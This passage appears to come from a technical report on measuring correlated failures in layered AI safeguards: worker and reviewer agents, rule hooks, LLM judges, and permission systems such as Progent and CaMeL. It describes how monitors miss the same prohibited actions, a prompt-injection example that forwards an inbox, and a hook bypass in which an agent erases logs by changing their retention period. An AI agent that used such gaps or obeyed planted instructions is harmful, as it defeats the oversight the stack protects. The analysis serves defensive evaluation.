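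The rules share neither a model nor training data with the judges, which probably explains much of the difference. Yang found no significant correlation between rules and judges but could not establish that they are independent, because they missed too few of the same cases to rule out a moderate correlation.

The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions in the test, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules to fill gaps exposed by the other. On those two collections, the rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even if two layers are independent, one that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other misses.

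The rules and judges shared more of their misses on cases from another team. Yang tried the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from the public test set RedCode-Exec, this time counting requests for review as misses. The rules missed 431 scripts, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap, while the overlap between two judges' misses was much closer to complete. None of Yang's tests included someone deliberately searching for actions that both layers miss.

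### Added coverage

The most direct way to compare candidates is by added coverage, the cases that a new layer stops and the existing stack lets through. As a rate, it is the joint miss rate without the new layer minus the joint miss rate with it. The three Claude judges together let through 26 of the 560 actions, so a fourth layer can stop at most 26:

| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Miss rate alone | Added coverage, out of 26 |
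|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 21 (8 by asking for human review) |
| The rules | 13.4% | 22 |
| The rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 10.0% | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

The rules stop slightly more of what the Claude judges let through than GPT-5.5 does, even though GPT-5.5 has a clearly lower miss rate. If nobody handles requests for review, GPT-5.5 adds only 13.

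The cloud pack shows that a layer can improve without the whole stack catching more. It caught 19 dangerous actions that the original rules had missed, 17 of them in the unfamiliar collection. All four judges had already caught those 17. Any group of three judges would also have caught the other two, so the pack added nothing to any of the four stacks of three judges. This was one pack, and another might cover cases that judges miss.

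The pack also increased the correlation between the rules and the judges. On the unfamiliar collection, φ between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27, even though the two missed no more actions together than before. The pack had removed misses that only the rules made, so Sonnet shared a larger fraction of those that remained. A higher φ therefore doesn't always mean a worse stack, and a company that chose layers by φ alone could reject an improvement.

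Karne's results for pairs of monitors can be read in the same way. WildGuard let through 177 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. The table shows what three other monitors would add to it, with every monitor at its original threshold:

| Monitor added to WildGuard | Caught alone, out of 344 | Added coverage, out of 177 | Harmless prompts flagged by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
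| gpt-oss-safeguard | 191 | 69 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 11 | 1.5% |
| Latent Guard | 83 | 25 | 1.9% |

Qwen3Guard catches more than Latent Guard when each runs alone, but adding it to WildGuard yields less than half as many extra catches as adding Latent Guard does. Latent Guard's extra catches come with more false flags, so a company has to weigh the added coverage of a new layer against the harmless requests it would block.

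To measure added coverage, testers only need to run each candidate on cases that the current stack lets through, but they need many such cases. If the stack has let through only five requests, a candidate that stops three of them is not clearly better than one that stops two.

### How permission systems decide

The company's hook is a blocklist, so it lets through any harmful action that its developers didn't think to forbid. A permission system instead lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else, so an oversight in the list usually blocks something useful.

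*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system of this kind. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent passes to it. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the rules. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

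Since every task needs different tools, a language model writes most of the rules. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email says to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The model proposes allowing the tools for this.
3. A program that solves logical formulas checks whether the proposed policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically.
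4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can reject it.
5. If the agent tries to forward the inbox anyway, no rule allows the call and the software blocks it.

Planted instructions of this kind are called prompt injections. On AgentDojo, a standard test of them, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few changes to approve.

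In these tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, yet Progent stopped most of the attacks that the agent would have carried out. This is largely because the model writes the first policy before it has seen any outside text, so a planted instruction cannot influence it. Keeping that policy unchanged throughout the task alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Sharing a model therefore matters less when the model writes the policy without seeing the misleading text and ordinary software enforces it.

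This protection doesn't cover the employee who wants the logs deleted. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and only outside text is hostile. If the employee asks to delete the logs, the model may well write a policy that allows it. Progent also supports fixed policies that task policies cannot override, and the company would need such a policy to protect its logs.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, which is error-prone. Progent can run as a separate server between the agent and its tools, which requires no changes to the agent, but it then cannot check tools built into the agent. Adding Progent to the agent's own code covers those as well.

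CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models to keep hostile text from reaching the one that makes decisions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a planning model never sees what tools return, while a second model reads that material but makes no decisions. The plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system checks where the data came from before each tool call. For example, it could allow an agent to email a report to its owner but block the same call if the address came from an untrusted web page.

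CaMeL requires changes to the agent's structure and, according to Shi and colleagues, makes the agent less useful. It also treats the user's request as trusted. Both systems are therefore much better suited to stopping an outsider's planted instructions than an employee's own prohibited request.

### Pairing a complex layer with a very simple one

Another possible advantage of fixed rules is that a sufficiently simple check might have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that this possibility can justify multiplying two probabilities even when the layers' failures are not independent.

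The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one, A, runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup, B, is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call a system like B possibly perfect, meaning that it may never fail in the way that matters.

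Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument takes four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, so it doesn't change the probability that A fails on a particular demand.
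4. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

Here pB is the probability that B's design is imperfect in any way, so B's miss rate on a set of test cases can't be used in its place. If B misses 1% of test cases, it is certainly imperfect, so pB equals 1 and the formula guarantees no more than A's own reliability. For the same reason, Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in final testing disproves the claim of perfection, and that the whole channel must then be replaced.

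People never know pA and pB exactly, and a doubt about one may also apply to the other. The designers might have misunderstood what the whole system was supposed to do, for instance. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared problems into one probability, C, and assume that both layers fail if one of them exists. With PA and PB as the best estimates of pA and pB in the absence of shared problems, the probability of failure is at most

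C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

In their example, C is one in 100,000, PA is one in 1,000 and PB is one in 100. The result is about two in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended this approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows what belongs in C. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. Separate equipment detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer suppressed that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and one was still classed as healthy. The independent alarm was useless because it relied on the same mistaken health check as the system it was backing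 up.

### Whether a policy hook meets the conditions

The company's current hook doesn't qualify because the worker can still erase the logs by changing their retention period, even if the hook matches its patterns flawlessly. One known way around the hook is enough to make pB equal to 1. Yang's rule layer fails for the same reason, since it missed 75 actions. It was nearly independent of the judges on the cases measured, but we can't use this argument to conclude the same about other cases.

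Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking properties taken directly from the system's safety goals, because lower-level specifications often contain the mistake the check is supposed to catch. For the company, that means protecting the log entries. It could configure the log server so that the agents' accounts can add entries but cannot delete them, alter them or change how long the server keeps them. The server would then refuse the deletion whatever command or explanation the worker used.

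This check is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. An engineer can list every permission the accounts have and try every operation that removes data. Suppose the company is then 99% confident that no gap exists, so PB is 1%, and that the worker and the reviewer both miss the same 5.5% of prohibited requests, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. The bound is then 0.055 × 0.01, or 0.055%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the agents' misses relate to the server's.

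That figure combines a 99% chance that the server lets nothing through with a 1% chance that it has a gap, in which case as many as 5.5% of prohibited requests could succeed. Someone who finds the gap could also use it repeatedly. A company should therefore report its confidence in the server separately from the agents' measured miss rate.

Shared problems may well matter more than either number. The worker might have access to an administrator's password, or its update software might run with full control of the log server. A backup process might overwrite the logs when the disk fills up. If the company puts the probability of such a problem at 0.1%, the bound rises to about 0.15%, mostly because of C. Removing the administrator's password from the worker's machine would then do more good than trying to prove the permissions correct.

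The company also has to decide what happens when the server doesn't respond or the disk is full. If the software treats a missing answer as permission, a timeout removes the protection. Refusing by default keeps the logs safe but can stop legitimate work. A monitor can also cause harm while working exactly as specified, if the specification is wrong for the situation. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 incident in which an Airbus A300 rolled very fast during a stall. Its monitoring equipment treated the fast rolling as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

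Many company policies can't be enforced mechanically, the way a log server can block deletions. Whether an email to a customer is misleading, for example, depends on what the words mean and what the customer already knows. Permissions can limit who receives the emails and how many the agent sends, but a model or a person must still judge the content.

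## Estimating common-mode failure from test results

When a company can't enforce a rule through permissions alone, it needs to know how often all its layers will miss the same request. To find out, it has to give every layer the same prohibited requests and count how many get past all of them. The result depends on several decisions made beforehand.

### Defining the event to prevent

Testers should first write down the outcome that the stack exists to prevent. For the invented company, that might be a firewall log entry disappearing or becoming unreadable because of an employee's request, no matter what the worker wrote or which command it used. The company should also decide whether to estimate the risk from a single request or from an employee who may try ten times.

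If a layer can refer a case to a person, testers have to decide in advance whether to count the referral as a catch or a miss. In Yang's study, this choice reversed five conclusions. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked when requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% when they counted as misses. A company whose reviewers are available for only part of the day may need both figures.

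A script can check some outcomes, such as whether log entries still exist, but others, such as whether an email is misleading, need a grader, and graders make errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around open models and used a language model to judge whether each response was harmful. When they graded the same response twice, the verdict changed 4.7% of the time. The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Counting the grader's refusals as safe outcomes would have understated the success rate of their main attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

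### Assembling the cases

The test cases should resemble the requests that the company expects, in roughly the same proportions. If disguised requests make up half of the test set but only 1% of real prohibited requests, the overall average will mostly reflect a rare situation. Tunctürk and colleagues sort cases into categories, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight each category by how often it arises in use. For a stack, testers should calculate the joint miss rate within each category before taking the weighted average. Multiplying the layers' overall averages would again assume that the layers fail independently.

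Companies often don't know the proportions, but they can try several. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of their cases would be of the simpler kind. When they varied that share from 5% to 35%, the range of their estimates for a system of three models widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Test cases can also reveal the answer. In Yang's data, 126 of the 560 descriptions of prohibited actions contained a revealing word. On the collection covering unfamiliar areas, a DeepSeek judge missed 7 of 87 prohibited actions when it didn't see the descriptions and none when it did. The company should test each layer with only the information it will have when deployed.

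Removing disputed cases makes a test set easier. Yang drew that collection from 224 cases, leaving out the 31 whose labels a human checker disagreed with. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the results provide little evidence about borderline actions. If employees' requests are often borderline, the company should have several people label those cases and report the results for them separately.

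### Running every layer on identical inputs

Logs from normal operation can show how many requests get past all three layers. But the reviewer never sees the requests that the worker refuses, so nobody can use these logs to calculate the correlation or predict what would happen if the company replaced the worker.

To fill this gap, testers run all three layers on every case, whatever the other layers decide. A worker that refuses produces no command for the reviewer and the hook to inspect, so for each request, testers can prepare one command that would carry it out. The worker receives only the request, the reviewer receives both, and the hook receives only the command.

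Testers can create a false correlation if they give the hook the worker's own command when the worker complies and a prepared one only when it refuses. Suppose the prepared commands are plain deletions, which the hook always blocks, while the worker sometimes finds a subtler method that the hook misses. The hook would then fail only in cases where the worker had complied, because only those cases included harder commands. Using prepared commands in every case avoids this distortion, but they may not match what the worker would really do, so the company also needs to test the assembled system.

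Testers should run each prepared command on a disposable machine with every check switched off, and discard any that leave the logs intact. Otherwise, a command that fails because of a typing error may look like a catch by every layer. A similarly misleading overlap appeared in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, where two safeguards blocked none of 800 prompts, so the outcome was always the unprotected model's own response. The two safeguards' records matched perfectly, with a φ of 1, because neither had done anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same inputs, which exposes such cases.

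### Repeating the runs

Because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, a single run gives only a rough estimate of how often a layer misses that request. Testers can run each layer several times on every request, sampling afresh each time. If the worker misses a request in 3 of 5 runs and the reviewer misses it in 4 of 5, the estimated chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Averaging these products over all requests gives the joint miss rate.

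For two copies of one layer, squaring 3/5 would give too high a figure because it also pairs each run with itself. Using only pairs of different runs gives (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a program to search for wordings that would make a model comply with each of 100 harmful requests. Separate searches against the unprotected model succeeded on similar sets of requests, with an average φ of 0.62. When they ran searches against each safeguard, φ between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding one safeguard that blocked nearly everything. Within the precision of the experiment, these values are no higher than those from repeating one test, so they are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they appear.

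Two runs aren't enough to set this standard. On a model that resisted the attack better, the first two runs gave a φ of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could change φ a lot.

Testers should also record which model produced each answer. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model. The substitution affected 79% of the prohibited actions in the unfamiliar collection but 32% in another collection, so comparing the collections partly meant comparing models. Miss rates can differ greatly between versions. In separate rounds of testing, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 prohibited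 actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Correlations between judges stayed in a similar range, but the company would still need to remeasure miss rates after an update.

### Recording the misses

Suppose that the company tests its three layers on 1,000 prohibited requests, running each layer once per request. The worker misses 100, the reviewer 100 and the hook 200. Every request belongs in exactly one row of this table of invented results:

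| Layers that missed the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| None | 690 |
| Worker only | 32 |
| Reviewer only | 32 |
| Hook only | 170 |
| Worker and reviewer only | 46 |
| Worker and hook only | 8 |
| Reviewer and hook only | 8 |
| All three | 14 |

Adding the 14 requests in the last row to each pair gives 60 joint misses for the worker and the reviewer, 22 for the worker and the hook, and 22 for the reviewer and the hook.

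Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 2 requests in 1,000 will get past the whole stack, but 14 do. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two agents. If the company treats them as one layer that misses 6% of requests and multiplies that by the hook's 20% miss rate, it predicts 12 in 1,000.

The company should keep the full table, because the totals for single layers and pairs are consistent with any number of triple misses from 0 to 22. It should also make a similar table for harmless requests, recording which layers stopped each one.

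### Conditional miss rates and φ

The easiest figure to interpret is a layer's miss rate on the requests that another layer missed. Of the 100 requests the worker missed, the reviewer also missed 60%, although it missed only 10% of all requests. The hook missed 22%, which is close to its overall rate of 20%. As a second layer, the hook would stop 78 of the worker's misses and the reviewer would stop 40, even though the hook misses twice as many requests overall.

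Rearranging the joint-miss formula gives φ from the same counts. For the worker and the reviewer,

φ = (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56

For the worker and the hook, it is

φ = (0.022 − 0.10 × 0.20) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.02

The highest φ that two layers can reach depends on their miss rates. With p₁ as the lower rate, it is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

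For the worker and the hook, that is 0.67. An observed value of 0.02 is small either way, but a φ of 0.6 for this pair would mean that the hook missed nearly everything the worker missed.

The company can compare the reviewer with a second run of the worker. Suppose that the second run also misses 100 requests, 82 of which the first run missed, giving a φ of 0.80. The second run would then stop 18 of the first run's misses, while the reviewer stops 40. The reviewer's instructions and its view of the command therefore help, even though both agents run on the same model. If the two runs had shared only 60 misses, the reviewer would have added no more than a second run.

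### The beta factor

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with redundant pumps and generators. One of their measures is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. A handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), splits a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part and a common-cause part:

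Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this to AI systems that check other AI systems. In their model, a shared cause makes both layers miss with probability c. Otherwise, each layer misses separately with probability q. For two layers with the same miss rate p,

p = c + (1 − c)q

joint miss = c + (1 − c)q²

Solving these two equations gives

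c = (joint miss − p²) / (1 − 2p + joint miss)

The numerator is the joint miss rate minus the product of the two layers' separate miss rates, and the denominator is the share of requests that both layers catch. For the worker and the reviewer, c is 0.05/0.86, or 0.058. Dividing c by the miss rate of 0.10 gives a β of about 0.58. Under this model, a shared cause accounts for 58 of their 60 joint misses and coincidence for the other 2.

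If the two layers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, then p₁p₂ replaces p² and p₁ + p₂ replaces 2p. Tunctürk and colleagues express the common-cause part as a fraction of the most reliable component's failures. For the worker and the hook, that fraction is about 0.03.

If β is 0.58, giving the reviewer a different model may still remove less than 58% of its misses, because the shared cause may be the difficulty of the requests. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that their model assumes that layers with no shared components are uncorrelated, but such layers can still miss the same hard cases. Separating the components would therefore remove at most the correlation that their model attributes to sharing them.

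The beta factor also works badly for three or more layers, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. It would predict that at least 58 requests in 1,000 get past the company's whole stack, including the hook, but the measured number is 14. It also implies that adding more copies of the agents would never bring the joint miss rate below 5.8%, but results from one pair can't establish that.

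The NRC uses a more detailed method for its own reactor models. Its alpha factors are the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The company can calculate a rough equivalent from the 310 requests that at least one layer missed. Of these, 75% were missed by exactly one layer, 20% by two, and 5% by all three. But alpha factors suit groups of similar components. Here they would hide that both agents failed in 46 of the 62 double misses, so the full table is more useful.

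The NRC handbook says that the beta factor may help when information about common causes is limited or a simple approach is enough. When Tunctürk and colleagues varied it across its full range, from 0 to 1, the upper estimate of their voting system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The beta factor matters much more when one refusal is enough to stop an action. For the company's two agents, increasing β from 0 to 1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 10%.

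An assumed value can also be badly wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a β of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family, and they state that they chose this value rather than measured it. For the company's agents, that value would predict 90 joint misses, but 60 occurred in the test.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a measure that is easier to explain to people who are deciding whether to pay for another layer. It is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates: multiply them together and take the square root for two layers, or the cube root for three. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is then

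n = ln(joint miss) / ln(g)

The worker and the reviewer each miss 10%, so g is 0.10 and n is ln(0.06)/ln(0.10) = 1.22, which means the two together are equivalent to 1.22 independent layers. For the worker and the hook, g is √(0.10 × 0.20) = 0.141 and n is 1.95. For all three layers, n is 2.06.

Even complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. If the best layer's misses are all shared by every other layer, the joint miss rate equals the best layer's rate, and this sets a floor:

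floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 for the worker and the reviewer, 1.18 for the worker and the hook, and 1.11 for all three. The worker and the hook score 1.95 on a scale from 1.18 to 2, so they are close to independent.

The floor matters most when one layer is very weak, like Yang's list of 50 forbidden patterns. When the list was paired with a judge, even complete overlap would have scored between 1.83 and 1.88, so the measured scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence of near-independence.

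The measure also doesn't show how many harmful requests get through. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of them score a perfect 2 but together let through 81%. Yang's four judges together scored only 1.65 when requests for human review counted as misses. A company buying four judges would still need their joint miss rate to decide whether the system was safe enough.

Here are the company's results together:

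| | Worker and reviewer | Worker and hook | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint misses in 1,000 | 60 | 22 | 14 |
| Predicted by multiplication | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Second layer's miss rate on the worker's misses | 60% | 22% | – |
| φ (maximum possible) | 0.56 (1) | 0.02 (0.67) | – |
| Beta factor | 0.58 | 0.03 | – |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers (floor) | 1.22 (1) | 1.95 (1.18) | 2.06 (1.11) |

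The joint miss rate of the whole stack is the figure to use for risk estimates. To choose between layers, the company needs each layer's added coverage, which it can calculate from the table of misses. Removing the reviewer would raise the number of requests that get through from 14 to 22, while removing the hook would raise it to 60. φ is useful for comparing a pair of layers with repeated runs or with published results, and β is useful in a safety analysis that already uses common-cause models. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers helps explain how much redundancy the company gets for its money.

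### Intervals and sample size

Another 1,000 requests of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 14 joint misses. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which 14 or more joint misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 14 or fewer would. For 14 in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%, far above the 0.2% that multiplication predicts.

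The interval for the two agents' joint miss rate is about 4.6% to 7.7%. Conditional rates are less certain because they rest on fewer cases. For example, the hook missed 22 of the 100 cases the worker missed, which is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 31%. Putting both limits of the joint miss rate into the formula for multiplication-equivalent layers gives about 1.8 to 2.4 for the whole stack, treating the layers' separate miss rates as known.

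A test with no joint misses also leaves a range of possible rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. Zero joint misses in 1,000 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 cases with no joint misses. The exact two-sided interval used for the other figures gives a higher limit, about 3.7/n.

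In Yang's data, for example, the fixed rules never missed the same action as any of the judges in one collection of 129 prohibited actions. This is weak evidence of diversity, because independence would also have predicted fewer than one joint miss for each pair. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the joint miss rate, and the rules missed 6.2% of the actions, so substantial overlap with a judge remained possible.

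The precision of the estimated joint miss rate depends mainly on the number of joint misses. The company would need about 100 of them to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, which at 1.4% means about 7,000 requests. It can run fewer checks by using the layers in sequence on most of the extra cases. Of 7,000 requests, the worker would miss about 700. Only those need to go to the reviewer, and only the 420 or so that the reviewer also misses need to go to the hook. The company can still calculate φ and make the other comparisons from the original 1,000 complete records.

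### Clustered cases and pooled datasets

These intervals assume that the 1,000 cases are independent, but test sets are often less varied than that. If testers wrote 100 scenarios and had a model reword each ten times, a layer that misses one wording of a scenario will often miss the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect. With n cases in groups of m, and a correlation r between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of cases is

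n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, the company's 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the interval for the joint miss rate widens from 0.8–2.3% to roughly 0.2–4.4%. Testers who don't know r can estimate the interval by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw whole scenarios at random from their data, with replacement, and recalculate the joint miss rate each time. Drawing single requests instead would ignore the clustering.

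Repeated runs of the same request are clustered too. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models each read safety records for nine chemical substances ten times. After excluding three failed calls, they had 267 results, but they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Their upper estimate of the best model's failure rate was 3.6% when they treated every run as a separate case and 33.5% when they counted by substance. On the second count, they could no longer tell whether that model or the three-model system was more reliable.

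Pooling datasets of unequal difficulty can make the two layers look correlated even if they fail independently on each dataset. Suppose that half of the company's 1,000 requests are ordinary, and that the worker misses 5% of these and the hook 10%. On the other half, which are unusual, the worker misses 15% and the hook 30%. If the layers are independent within each half, they will on average both miss 2.5 ordinary requests and 22.5 unusual ones, for a total of 25. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 10% and 20% predicts only 20. If employees send both kinds of request equally often, 25 is the correct number for the risk estimate. But the correlation comes from the mixture of requests and would change if the mixture did.

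Pooling can also hide a correlation. Yang's rules did worst on the unfamiliar collection, but Yang's figures imply that Claude Sonnet missed only 3 of the 87 prohibited actions there and did worse elsewhere. Pooling the collections therefore makes the two layers seem to miss different actions.

The odds ratio shows the effect. It is the number of cases both layers missed times the number both caught, divided by the product of the two counts in which only one layer missed. Independence gives 1, and larger values mean more overlap. For the rules and Sonnet, the pooled odds ratio was 0.72, but it was 1.74 when Yang combined the results from within each collection using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel method. Across the four judges, the combined ratios with the rules ranged from 1.74 to 3.96. None was statistically significant, so they may reflect chance, but the near-zero correlations in the pooled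 data make the rules look more independent than the separate collections do.

The correlations between judges persisted within collections. For Haiku and Opus, the odds ratio fell only from 15.2 to 12.8. Testers should also check whether the collections differ too much to combine. Yang did this with the Breslow–Day test, which found a clear difference for one of the ten pairs, GPT-5.5 and Opus. In that pair, the Opus answers came from different model versions in different collections.

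### When a test finds no significant correlation

The company's worker and hook missed 22 requests together, compared with 20 expected. Nogueira and colleagues give a way to test whether such a difference could be due to chance. If two layers miss F₁ and F₂ of T cases, and O is the number that both miss, then

E = F₁F₂/T

z = (O − E) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

A z value above about 2 would be unlikely under independence. The value is 0.5 for the worker and the hook, and 17.6 for the worker and the reviewer. The calculation assumes that every case is equally likely to be missed, so Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately.

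A low z doesn't show that two layers are independent, because z also depends on the size of the test. The formula can be rearranged to z = φ√(T − 1), so with 100 cases, φ has to reach about 0.2 before the result is significant. If each layer misses 10% of cases, a φ of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from the 1% expected under independence to 2.8%. A company that found no significant correlation in such a test and assumed independence could therefore underestimate its joint miss rate by almost two thirds.

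Showing that layers are close to independent takes an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance how large a departure would be acceptable, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Yang chose odds ratios between 0.5 and 2 for the fixed rules and each judge, and set this limit before collecting the final verdicts from three of the judges. Every pair failed:

| Fixed rules paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
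|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Claude Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

The first three pairs had too few misses for the test to succeed. Even with an odds ratio of exactly 1, the interval would have been wider than the acceptable range. GPT-5.5's interval is especially wide because the model missed only eight prohibited actions, two of which the rules also missed.

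Yang had also specified a looser limit, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30, which all four pairs met. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses clearly overlapped (odds ratio about 8.5), met it too. Yang had planned this comparison to test the limit and rejected the limit because of it, so independence remained unproven.

The company's invented results would pass Yang's main test, because the odds ratio for the worker and the hook is 1.14, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8. But at these miss rates, an odds ratio of 2 would mean about 32 joint misses in 1,000, compared with the 20 expected under independence. The company should choose its limit by deciding how many additional joint misses it could accept. It doesn't need to establish independence to estimate the risk, because it has measured the joint miss rate directly.

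### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

The company will want to know why the worker and the reviewer both missed the same 60 requests. A reviewer on another model should help if the cause is the shared model, but it may miss the same requests if they are simply difficult.

Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing requests of similar difficulty, but the answer can depend heavily on how they measure difficulty. Suppose another vendor's model labels 200 of the company's 1,000 requests hard and the other 800 easy. The worker and the reviewer each miss 80 of the hard requests and 20 of the easy ones. If their misses were independent within each group, they would both miss 80 × 80/200 = 32 hard requests and 20 × 20/800 = 0.5 easy ones, or 32.5 in total. Independence across the whole set predicted 10, so difficulty accounts for 22.5 of the 50 excess joint misses, or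 45%.

Now suppose that a different model labels only 100 requests hard. The agents' misses are the same as before, but each agent now has 70 misses among the hard requests and 30 among the other 900. The expected number of joint misses is then 49 + 1 = 50, and difficulty accounts for 80% of the excess.

Yang encountered this problem with real data. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, then calculated how much of the excess overlap this explained:

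| Layers used to measure difficulty | Human review counts as a catch | Human review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the fixed rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The estimate ranges from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the definition of a miss and the layers used. Adding the rules lowers the estimate because their misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for judges. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true share. A larger sample would narrow the uncertainty around each estimate, but it wouldn't show which measure of difficulty is right.

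Alotaibi and Ahmed got 71% by comparing requests on which the unprotected model was equally easy to attack, and 83% by fitting a statistical model of difficulty to data from the same experiment. On their more resistant model, the first method gave 34%.

Overlap that remains after adjusting for difficulty doesn't prove a shared flaw either, because the difficulty measure may be incomplete. Yang tested for one specific shared flaw by checking whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were more likely to get past two judges at once. They were less likely to, but the test for the most heavily disguised commands rested on at most three joint misses per pair of judges.

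The company can decide without knowing what caused the shared misses. It can run a candidate reviewer from another vendor on the 60 requests that both agents missed and count how many it stops. It should also rerun the current reviewer on the same 60, because random variation will make it catch some of them the second time. If the candidate stops 35 and the current reviewer stops 10, the change is probably worthwhile. If both stop about 10, the company should look for a different kind of check.

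## Testing the assembled system against an adaptive adversary

In the company's test, 14 in 1,000 prohibited requests got past all three layers. That figure describes employees whose requests resemble those in the test set, not an adaptive adversary, who changes their requests in response to the defences they meet. The risk from an adaptive adversary depends on whether they can find a request that works and how long it takes them, and once they have one they can send it again.

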